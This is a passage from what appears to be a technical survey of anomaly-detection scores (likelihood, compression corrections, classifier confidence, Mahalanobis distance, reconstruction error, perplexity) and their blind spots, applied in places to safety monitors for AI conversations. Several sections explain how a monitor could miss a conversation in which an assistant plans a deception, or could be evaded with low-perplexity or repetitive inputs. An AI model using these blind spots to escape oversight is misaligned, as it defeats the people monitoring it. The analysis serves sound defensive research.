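The last row shows that a better model can be a worse reference. PixelCNN++ codes CIFAR-10 photographs in far fewer bits than Glow, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so subtracting its likelihood makes ordinary photographs look strange. References with the same architecture as the detector worked best on average. Training the reference on images closer to the subject also helped. In distinguishing one type of brain scan from three others, AUROC was 0.533 with no reference, 0.683 with the general image model and 0.783 with a model trained on all four types.

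### Coding an input on its own terms

The idea of comparing code lengths is older than these image detectors. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to code "in itself" than with the best code for typical sequences. The comparison needs both lengths. If typical data are flips of a fair coin, every run of 100 flips takes 100 bits under the typical code, so 100 heads stands out only because it takes fewer bits when coded in itself. If the typical coin lands heads nine times in ten, a run with heads and tails exchanged compresses in itself just as well as a typical run, and it stands out only because it takes more bits under the typical code.

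They insist on counting the overhead. A decoder has to be told that a special code is in use and how long the sequence is, and if those bits are free, it becomes far too easy to find a short description of anything. For coin flips, the cost of coding a run on its own terms is about

l × H + 1.5 log₂ l + τ,

where l is the number of flips, H is the entropy of a coin with the observed proportions, and τ is a fixed cost for announcing the special code. *Atypicality for Heart Rate Variability Using a Pattern-Tree Weighting Method* (2017) adds a fixed header in the same way.

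For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with τ set at 10 bits for illustration, a run of 100 heads takes 15 bits under the ordinary code and 20 bits when coded on its own terms, including τ, so it isn't atypical. A run of 1,000 heads takes 152 bits under the ordinary code and 25 on its own terms, so it clearly is. Runs of heads become atypical at 136 flips, because in shorter runs the overhead of the separate code exceeds the bits it saves, even though the sequence is perfectly regular.

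Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, apply a similar idea to VAEs, but without counting bits of overhead. They readjust the encoder, the part that turns an image into a hidden code, to suit one test image, and record how much the image's likelihood improves. A large improvement suggests that the image was unfamiliar. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.875 on house numbers, 0.974 on constant colours and 0.994 on noise. When they let the rest of the network adapt too, AUROC on noise fell to 0.002, because the network can then overfit any image, ordinary or strange. Høst-Madsen and colleagues guard against this by counting the overhead.

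### How the correction fails

The choice of compressor can determine the result. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. But JPEG2000 was the best of the three for house numbers against CIFAR-10 (0.974, compared with 0.787 for PNG).

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked whole datasets by how well they compress, and the rankings under PNG and several other methods had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. This is some reassurance about compressors in general, but the corrected score depends on the number of bits, and two compressors can produce the same order but with different gaps between the datasets.

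Osada and colleagues found more serious failures using Glow and JPEG2000. With house numbers as the ordinary data, the corrected score had an AUROC of only 0.081 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the correction can reverse the ranking in a case where plain likelihood usually works. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, AUROC was 0.941 on house numbers but 0.360 on TinyImageNet. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.875 on TinyImageNet with the same type of model and the same compression format. The two experiments differed in their comparison images and training, among other things, but neither paper explains such a large gap, so a developer would have to test the score on the actual system.

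Overcorrection is a particular risk when the model's likelihoods differ little between kinds of input. For the VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting PNG length raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.193 to 0.912 but lowered it on random noise from 1.000 to 0.032. They argue that the subtraction overcorrects because noise and photographs differ much more in compressed length than in the VAE's likelihood.

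Mismatched units may partly explain this result. Uniform noise has an entropy of 8 bits per value, so no model can average less than 8 bits on it, yet the paper lists 5.98 for the VAE. If that figure is in natural-log units, it equals 8.6 bits. Subtracting a length in bits from a likelihood in natural-log units would overcorrect and could produce this reversal. With matching units, noise should score about zero or higher, because a compressor can store it almost unchanged. It could then rank below photographs only if the VAE coded photographs no better than PNG does.

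A trained reference model lacks this protection. If it and the detector give an input equally low likelihoods, the two cancel and the input looks ordinary. Suppose the detector encodes a patch of static at 15.8 bits per dimension and the reference model at 15.9. The ratio score is −0.1, although the raw score would have flagged the patch. When Osada and colleagues used a reference model trained on TinyImageNet to detect static averaged in blocks two pixels wide, AUROC was 0.735, compared with 1.000 when they used a compressor.

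It is unclear whether the correction removes the preference for simple images within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues combined Glow's density with JPEG complexity, and the new ranking of CIFAR-10 images still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG complexity alone. They conclude that the correction can move the boundary between datasets without removing the preference. However, their measure of JPEG complexity is larger for simpler images, so adding it would strengthen the preference. Unless they reversed the sign first, the result is weak evidence against the score of Serrà and colleagues.

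Subtraction also assumes that one bit of compressed length should always offset one bit of likelihood. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), which tests whether a model has memorised particular images, instead divides its test statistic by complexity raised to a fitted power. Osada and colleagues use no fixed formula. They record two numbers for each ordinary image, its compressed length and the density of its code in the flow, and flag new images for which that pair of numbers is rare. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.83 on all twelve strange datasets, including 0.886 on TinyImageNet.

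Even this version can fail in the middle of a graded series. Osada and colleagues tested iResNet, another flow, on static averaged over increasingly large blocks. AUROC was above 0.99 for every block width except four pixels, where it was 0.108. A tester who tried only fine static and plain colours would have missed this failure.

### What would have to change for text

The same subtraction is possible for text if both terms use the same unit. A perplexity of 8 is 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per character if tokens average four characters. A developer can then subtract the compressed length in bits per character.

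Overhead matters more for text than it did for images. Serrà and colleagues left out file headers, but all their images had the same number of values, so a fixed header would have shifted every score equally. Texts vary in length, and the gzip format adds at least 18 bytes to each, which is 2.4 bits per character for a message of 60 characters and 0.024 for one of 6,000. A short message also usually has little repetition for the compressor to use. Both effects increase the compressed size per character and lower S, so a short strange message can look more ordinary than a long one.

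The larger problem is that a file compressor contains almost no information about language. Programs like gzip look for repeated strings and frequent characters. They typically need two to three bits per character for long English texts, while a strong language model needs less than one. The invented figures below, in bits per character, illustrate the effect of this gap.

| Text | Language model | Compressor | S |
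|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.8 | 2.8 | −2.0 |
| One sentence repeated fifty times | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Fluent conversation in which the assistant plans a deception | 0.8 | 2.8 | −2.0 |

The correction flags the repeated sentence, which is the text equivalent of a single-colour image. It would also tend to flag harmless forms and boilerplate. It doesn't help detect the deceptive conversation, because the wording has a typical probability under the model and compresses about as well as ordinary text.

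A better reference model would already capture grammar and common vocabulary, so the ratio could isolate what is specific to the monitored traffic. Ren and colleagues suggest treating very common words as the background of a text, and Schirrmeister and colleagues propose training the general model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A pretrained language model is the obvious choice today. The image results are a reason to give it the same architecture as the model it corrects, and to test it on text to which both models assign very low probability, where a ratio can lose a signal that the raw likelihood had.

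## Do classifiers, distances and reconstruction errors fail in the same way?

The scores in the last four sections all start from a model of how probable an input is. Many detectors instead use a classifier's confidence, the distance between activations, or the error a network makes when it reconstructs its input. Some of these scores work much better on house numbers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers for the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.083. But scores of this kind can also fall as inputs become stranger, for reasons that have little to do with entropy.

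### Confidence that grows with scale

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the top class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. The anomaly score is one minus that probability, so a wide gap makes an input look ordinary.

Hein and colleagues prove that the gap grows without limit for almost any input that someone keeps multiplying by larger and larger numbers. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The proof goes as follows:

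1. Each unit is either on or off, and while none of them switches, every logit is a straight-line function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one set of straight-line functions in each.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
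3. In that last region each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others for ever, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same linear coefficients in a region, an assumption that a trained network would very rarely violate.

The table shows two invented cases with two classes. In the middle column, the gap is 0.5 times the scale, and the anomaly score falls from the start. In the right-hand column, the input starts 2 logits on one side of the boundary between the classes, crosses it at scale 3, and then moves away on the other side.

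| Scale of the input | Score if the gap is 0.5 × scale | Score if the input crosses a boundary at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.0009 |

The score in the right-hand column is non-monotone, so a tester who stopped at scale 3 would conclude that the detector works well.

Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but the score still falls, only at a larger scale. With a constant of 10, the score in the middle column reaches 0.007 at scale 100 instead of scale 10. The same reasoning applies when an input moves along any straight line, including when only one feature grows. This fits what Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà found in intensive-care records, where AUROC fell as they multiplied one measurement by larger factors.

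The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tried the construction anyway. They multiplied random static until a classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then clipped every value to the permitted range. At that factor, about seven values in eight end up at maximum brightness. After this clipping, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

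Their remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, on which the network has to spread its probability evenly over the classes. For each noise image, the training procedure searches for the version that makes the network most confident, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and trains on that version. On such worst-case noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.035. Training on plain noise alone did not help (0.032), but adding the search raised the AUROC to 0.999, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

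The retrained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still holds for it. Retraining helped with static, raising the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. But a house-number classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to about half of the scaled and clipped images. The training also didn't help with subtler cases, since the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs hardly changed (0.856 before, 0.852 after). Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture could remove the problem, and they show that one exists. Its logits shrink with distance from the training points, so its predicted probabilities far away approach an even split between the classes.

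The theorem has no direct counterpart for text, because a sentence can't be multiplied by a number. But it would matter for a small ReLU classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, if unusual text made those activations larger.

### Drifting towards the usual answer

Strange inputs often make activations smaller. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's outputs tend to converge on a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that guess is the share of each class in the training data.

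Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. To measure strangeness separately from the network's own output, they trained another small model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant guess. The evidence is weaker for text than for images because they kept only the reviews that the model misclassified, in order to enlarge the shift between groups of reviewers. A classifier tends to be less confident where it is wrong, whether or not the input is strange.

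Their explanation is that the weights of each layer respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that mattered in training. Activations from strange inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the network's biases, the constants it adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the activations of a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

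For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the constant guess gives each class 10%, so confidence falls and the anomaly score rises, as it should. But if 99% of a safety classifier's training conversations were benign, its best constant guess is a 1% chance of harm. Its harm score for a request could then drift from 95% in plain wording towards 1% as the request's form becomes stranger, falling below any reasonable threshold. Kang and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, so this is an inference from their results. A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations would instead drift towards 50%, and whether it flagged the request would depend on the threshold.

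One proposal is to choose the training objective so that the best guess made without seeing the input is a cautious action. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a network predicts the reward for each possible choice, with 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without seeing the image, naming any one of the ten classes earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so it is better to decline. As the images became noisier, this network declined more often, while a standard classifier almost never did.

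The same design could work for a safety monitor, but the penalty for approving harmful conversations would have to be large. Suppose that approving a benign conversation earns 1 point, approving a harmful one loses c points, and sending a conversation to a reviewer earns nothing. If 99% of the training data is benign, approving everything earns 0.99 − 0.01c points per conversation on average. Sending everything to a reviewer is therefore better than approving everything only if c is above 99.

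Confidence grows without limit in one result and fades in the other because the changes to the input affect the size of the activations differently. Scaling an input up eventually enlarges the activations that drive the logits apart, while rotating a digit, blurring a face or adding noise to a photograph usually shrinks them. Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, and both fit this explanation. Digits altered deliberately to cause errors produced larger activations and moved the output away from the constant guess. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network that estimates age. The network gave higher ages to noisier pictures, possibly because it treated the speckle as wrinkles.

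### Perfect copies of distant points

Reconstruction scores usually come from an autoencoder, which rebuilds each input from a short code. In theory, a network trained on ordinary data will rebuild strange data badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can rebuild strange data well, however far it is from the training data.

Suppose the data are points close to the line y = x, with both coordinates between 0 and 10. The best single-number code records the position along the line, and the reconstruction is the nearest point on the line. The point (1, 0) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.71. The point (1000, 1000) is reconstructed with zero error. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the first point and pass the second, even though the second is about 1,400 units from the nearest data.

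Bouman and Heskes prove the general version for autoencoders whose layers are all linear. Such a network perfectly reconstructs every point on the flat surface that best fits the data, and that surface extends infinitely. Along any straight line that starts on the surface, the error either stays at zero or grows in proportion to the distance, so it never falls. The ranking of two inputs can still be badly wrong, because an input far from the data but on the surface has a lower error than one near the data but slightly off the surface.

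Networks with ReLU units behave in much the same way outside the data, for the same reason as in the confidence theorem. Far enough out, no unit switches on or off, so the network is linear from there on. In small two-dimensional experiments, Bouman and Heskes found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. They also found low errors in the gap between two clusters. An input moving from one cluster to the other passes through a zone that the network reconstructs badly, then one without data that it reconstructs well, so the score rises and then falls. Smooth units, which level off at high and low values, removed most of the low errors far from the data but not those between clusters.

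For images, they trained an autoencoder to compress handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s into codes of two numbers, then searched for codes that gave a low reconstruction error. One such code lay beyond the codes of all the training images. The image rebuilt from it shared some strokes with the digits but looked like none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

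The search was designed to find a large gap like this. The autoencoder itself had produced the strange image, and a network is probably good at reproducing its own outputs. Whether the effect appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and even the stage of training. The experiment therefore shows that such images exist, but gives little evidence about how often one would turn up by accident. Their existence alone may still be a problem for a monitor that someone is trying to evade.

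### New content that leaves no trace

All these scores depend on what the network represents. A classifier trained to distinguish dogs from trucks has features for fur and wheels, but may have none for what makes a new kind of object different. In 2022, two researchers proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors based on a classifier's largest logit succeed mainly because strange images lack familiar features, and rarely because the network detects new ones.

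They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and showed it all ten. Images of the six known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four. They then took a network trained on larger photographs and blurred the main object in each one to find which features responded to it. The strength of those features accounted for nearly all of the variation in score among unfamiliar objects.

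If the hypothesis is right, the detector should make errors in both directions. It should flag a familiar object as strange when the object's features are hidden. Blurring the familiar objects while leaving the unfamiliar ones sharp lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. The detector should also miss an unknown machine shown beside a dog, because the dog's features keep the "dog" logit high however odd the machine is. The researchers did not test this second prediction, but it follows directly from how the score works.

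Measuring distances between activations does not avoid this problem, because the distances use the same features. On the CIFAR-10 split, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the largest logit. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised the largest logit's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Unfamiliar images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, so the detector had better features but was still measuring a lack of familiarity.

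Later methods try to recover information that the network discards. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes consistent misses to new features that a pretrained network captures poorly, and reduces them by also scoring the part of the input that the known features don't explain. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute misses to the small weights that a classifier learns for features it doesn't need. These weights help separate the known classes but suppress information about unknown ones. Their detector compares features before and after the weights are applied, and it beat earlier methods on several architectures. Neither approach can recover information that the network never computed.

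### Red ink and black ink

A network may represent a strange feature and still give it little weight. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with medical images. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

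One study trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts. It then tested 40 detection methods on photographs that contained them. Most methods detected black ink less well than red ink, even though black looks less like the reddish lesions the networks were trained to classify. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

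The researchers also recoloured the charts, because photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in more than colour. They turned reddish charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most methods again did worse on the black versions.

In another experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the network but kept the strange objects the same. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After they darkened the heart in every image and retrained, it was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares instead. This is the study's best evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned to detect.

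The size of the effect depends on the type of score. On the real skin images, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use a network's internal features but only 1.5 points for methods based on its output or last layer. The proposed explanation is that distances like Mahalanobis give less weight to changes along directions in which ordinary data vary a lot. Colour varies a lot among ordinary lesions, so a large change in colour can count for less than a small change in something that rarely varies.

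The measurements support this explanation only moderately. Directions with more variance tended to be more sensitive to the colour of the ink, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colours for several methods, even when the researchers chose the directions using the charts and tested on the ink. Varying the colours of the training images was less dependable, as it helped some methods and hurt others, and the stronger version lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

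AUROC for the dissimilar colours mostly stayed above 0.5, so detection became worse without the ranking reversing. The ranking did reverse for a nearest-neighbour distance on photographs of metal nuts, where AUROC fell from 0.71 for similar ink to 0.37 for dissimilar ink, but that test had only 16 strange images in total. The result also depends on which layer supplies the features. For the Mahalanobis distance, red ink was easier to detect at most layers, but not all. Colour also matters only for small objects. The researchers left out charts that covered more than a tenth of the picture because the methods detected those almost perfectly in every colour.

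The classifier was also less accurate on images with these marks, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 points for black, so a detector that misses such images lets through many that the classifier gets wrong.

### How long is the feature vector?

The Mahalanobis distance can also be too sensitive to the overall size of the activations. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studies detectors that measure the distance from an input's features to the mean of the nearest class. It finds that for many image classifiers this distance depends heavily on the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Inputs with long vectors therefore look strange and inputs with short ones look ordinary, whether or not they come from the training distribution.

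Müller and Hein checked this by changing the length of strange images' feature vectors. The images became easier to detect when the vectors were stretched and harder when they were shrunk. Some images have short vectors to begin with. An image that is all black, or all one other colour, varies so little that it barely activates the network, and the Mahalanobis distance often fails to flag it. Likelihood also gave plain-coloured images low anomaly scores, but because they are easy to predict.

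With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis distance on one strong ImageNet classifier missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a collection of photographs that show none of ImageNet's classes. It missed 31.3% on a slightly less accurate classifier. The lengths of the feature vectors varied far more in the first classifier than the distance assumes. Dividing every vector by its length before measuring distances improved detection across 44 ImageNet models and also helped detect artificial noise.

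Researchers disagree about whether strange inputs generally have shorter vectors. Kang and colleagues found that they usually do, and the lower activations in the familiarity experiments suggest the same. Responding to earlier work that reported this finding, Müller and Hein argue that it came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time and doesn't hold in general. Both sides have measurements to support them, so a developer would have to check the specific network.

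Shorter feature vectors can have opposite effects on confidence scores and distance scores. Smaller features give smaller logits, so confidence usually drops and a confidence score flags the input. They can also reduce the input's Mahalanobis distance from the reference, so a distance score passes it. The section after next works out when this happens for language model activations. Dividing each vector by its length avoids the problem, but it also discards the length in networks where it would have been informative.

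### Far inputs are usually easier

This behaviour is unusual on standard image tests, where inputs far from the training data are generally easier to detect than near ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) grades unfamiliar classes by their distance from the known ones in a tree of categories, from one step to seven. The closest classes are the hardest to detect because a classifier confidently mistakes them for known ones. The work on the familiarity hypothesis shows the same pattern on ImageNet. The largest logit had an AUROC of 0.818 for a set of clearly different classes and 0.732 for a set of similar ones. The Mahalanobis distance was worse on both, at 0.635 and 0.515, but it also detected the clearly different classes more easily.

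Hein and colleagues found the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits, but not in a classifier of photographs. All figures are AUROCs for the confidence of an ordinary network.

| Training data | OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 0.883 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.972 |
| Digits | Grey photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 |
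| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 0.827 |

For digits, detection improved steadily as the images looked less like writing. For CIFAR-10, smoothed noise was slightly harder to detect than photographs of other animals and vehicles, even though it is about as unlike the training data as an image can be. The differences are small, and all three results are far better than chance, but they don't support a rule that inputs farther from the training data are always easier to detect.

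The benchmark results are good evidence that confidence and distance scores do not generally fall as inputs become stranger, but much weaker evidence that a particular detector is free of this fault. Most of the strange images in these tests are natural photographs of other subjects. They differ from the training data in many ways, and a score needs to respond to only one of those differences to detect them. The failures in this section came from inputs that differed greatly from the training data in one respect, such as scale, colour or the size of the activations, or that someone had deliberately searched for.

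## Which unusual texts look predictable to a language model?

Perplexity is the obvious anomaly score for text. A developer trains a language model on ordinary traffic and flags any text the model predicts poorly. The examples below use average surprise per token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This average ranks texts in the same order as perplexity.

Like image likelihood, perplexity gives low anomaly scores to low-entropy inputs. In text, these are repeated phrases, filled-in forms and software logs. The customer chats used to build a monitor may include no server logs, but after a few lines in the same format, the next line of a log is easy to predict.

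### One phrase, many copies

Suppose ordinary chat messages average 2 nats per token. A strange five-token phrase averages 8 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.05 on every repeat. The table gives the average for the phrase alone and for a 100-token chat message with the phrase added at the end. All the figures are invented.

| Copies of the phrase | Phrase alone | Chat message plus phrase |
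|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The score in the right-hand column is non-monotone. A message ending in fifty copies scores lower than one ending in a single copy, though almost everyone would find the fifty copies stranger. A threshold of 2.2 would flag the message with one copy and pass every message with two or more.

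The first copy's surprise stays in the message's total, which grows from 240 nats with one copy to about 252 with fifty. The average falls only because the number of tokens grows much faster. Using the total as the score would be worse, since any long message would look strange. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested both scores on a model fine-tuned on paragraph-length film reviews, with reviews of one or two sentences as the out-of-distribution texts. Perplexity, which is computed from the average, had an AUROC of 0.969, while the total had one near 0.

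The pattern in the table is well documented. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable under OpenAI's GPT-2. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. They were trying to explain why programs that search for the most probable continuation get stuck in loops. Human text had higher perplexity than those loops but lower perplexity than text sampled freely from the model. They concluded that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, which is the reasoning behind the two-sided typicality test.

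Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how token probabilities changed over 100 repeats of a sentence, using a model trained on Wikipedia articles. At the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original sentence. The average probability then rose almost steadily before levelling off. The effect was weaker for sentences made of random tokens, so repeated gibberish should look strange for longer than repeated prose.

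A long run of repeats is likely to continue, but the model probably overestimates how likely. Human writing very rarely repeats a whole sentence back to back (0.02% in the Wikipedia collection), so one repeat is weak evidence that a loop has begun. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to lower the probability of each further repeat, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. A detector trained this way might catch more repeated text, but Xu and colleagues used the method only to improve generation.

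The effect also occurs in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable in all of them. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in two speech models. The more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations, the more often the models used it over the next 20 seconds.

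*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) tests how scores change when copies of a text's last four words are added to its end. A version of BARTScore, an average log-likelihood that researchers use to rate text quality, rose from −2.168 for the original texts to −1.889 with ten copies, −1.721 with twenty and −1.652 with thirty. An anomaly score that used the same log-likelihood, with less likely texts scoring higher, would have fallen at every step.

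Researchers who use perplexity to judge generated text distrust low values. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored altered model outputs with Llama 3.1 8B, found that incoherent, repetitive answers could have low perplexity, and disregarded those results as not meaningful. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity alongside a measure of vocabulary diversity and the share of repeated four-word sequences. A monitor could also measure repetition and flag repetitive text whatever its perplexity.

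Text can also be easy to predict without repeating itself. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared 50-character snippets and found lower perplexity for those that appear word for word in a large collection of web text. Boilerplate copied from the web should therefore score low even where it is unexpected. Rewriting by an AI system can lower perplexity too. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal stories had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, compared with 17.7 for versions rewritten by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's versions and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If human writing is the reference, machine-written text would tend to look slightly more ordinary than human text. Someone trying to evade a monitor could also construct low-perplexity inputs deliberately.

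### New styles and new subjects

Perplexity detects many unusual texts well, especially those in an unfamiliar style. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* fine-tuned GPT-2 on short film reviews and tested it on reviews of businesses. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for a classifier's confidence. In another test, AUROC rose as the passages of unrelated text appended to the inputs grew from 25 words to 200.

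Perplexity does less well when only the subject changes. With the five most common categories of a news site as the reference and the other categories as out-of-distribution texts, perplexity scored 0.602 and the classifier 0.789. Harmful conversations often deal with inappropriate subjects in ordinary language, so this result suggests that perplexity will be poor at detecting misaligned conversations. The section after next covers those conversations.

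The worst results came from test sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in language models. The reference dataset was MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if the second sentence in a pair follows from the first.

| Test set | How its sentence pairs differ | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | Built from templates | 0.983 |
| Spelling errors | One word misspelt | 0.439 |
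| Numerical reasoning | About quantities, with much shared wording | 0.275 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 |
| Antonyms | Second sentence swaps one word for its opposite | 0.045 |

A simple classifier trained on labelled examples separated each of these sets from MNLI with an AUROC of at least 0.973, so the differences were easy to find. The paper attributes the last three results to repetition. In the antonym pairs, for instance, the second sentence is almost a copy of the first. The spelling result is harder to explain, because a misspelt word should make a text less predictable. The altered pairs may have differed from the reference pairs in some other way, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from an AUROC just below 0.5.

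HANS is an important exception, since its pairs follow templates and the two sentences in each pair share most of their words. A template makes text predictable only if the model has learned it, either in training or from earlier in the same text. The detector scored each pair separately, so it could not learn the HANS templates from earlier pairs.

### When the model scores its own output

Perplexity can also measure how predictable a model's own output is, given its input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The paper also measured how many short word sequences each collection of documents shared with the training articles, as an independent guide to how unusual the collection was. New BBC articles had an overlap of 7.3%.

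| Documents to summarise | Overlap with training articles | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 6.2% | 0.424 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 5.3% | 0.665 |
| Reddit stories | 2.8% | 0.909 |
| Forum discussions | 2.7% | 0.800 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.2% | 0.851 |

The ranking was reversed only for the most familiar documents, so this result does not show the score falling for the strangest inputs. The model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", whatever they were about. A stock sentence like this could easily get a low perplexity, because perplexity measures how predictable the summary is, not how strange the article is. Averaging perplexity over ten random variations of the network raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles only to 0.497, which is about chance.

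Results for English–French translation were worse. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.392 for legal texts, 0.363 for medical texts, 0.359 for film subtitles and 0.343 for texts about information technology. A detector should arguably pass the legal texts, because they shared nearly as many word sequences with the training data as ordinary test sentences did. But the subtitles had an overlap of only 2.8%, the same as passages from the Koran, for which the AUROC was 0.657. Subtitles are probably easier to predict because they contain many short stock phrases.

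Perplexity also predicted summary quality less well as the documents became less familiar. Its rank correlation with human ratings (sign reversed, so that higher is better) was 0.256 for BBC articles, 0.186 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.081 for Reddit stories and 0.068 for chat dialogues. Each figure is based on only 100 summaries. Even so, low perplexity seems least informative on unfamiliar inputs, where a developer would most want a warning.

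### Comparing a model with its parent

A developer who has fine-tuned a language model on ordinary traffic already has the general-purpose model that a likelihood ratio needs, namely the pretrained one they started from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio

S(x) = p(x) under the pretrained model / p(x) under the fine-tuned model.

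Fine-tuning should make ordinary traffic more probable and leave most other text about as probable as before, so a high ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability suggests an unusual text. In principle, this solves the problem of repetition. Suppose ordinary chat has a loss of 2.3 nats per token under the pretrained model and 2.0 after fine-tuning, while the fifty copies have a loss of 0.21 under both. The log ratio is then −0.3 per token for chat and 0 for the copies, so the copies now get a higher anomaly score than chat.

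The table compares this ratio with plain likelihood, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Reference → OOD texts | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → short film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts → long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Spoken commands → two new kinds of command | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant queries → queries outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
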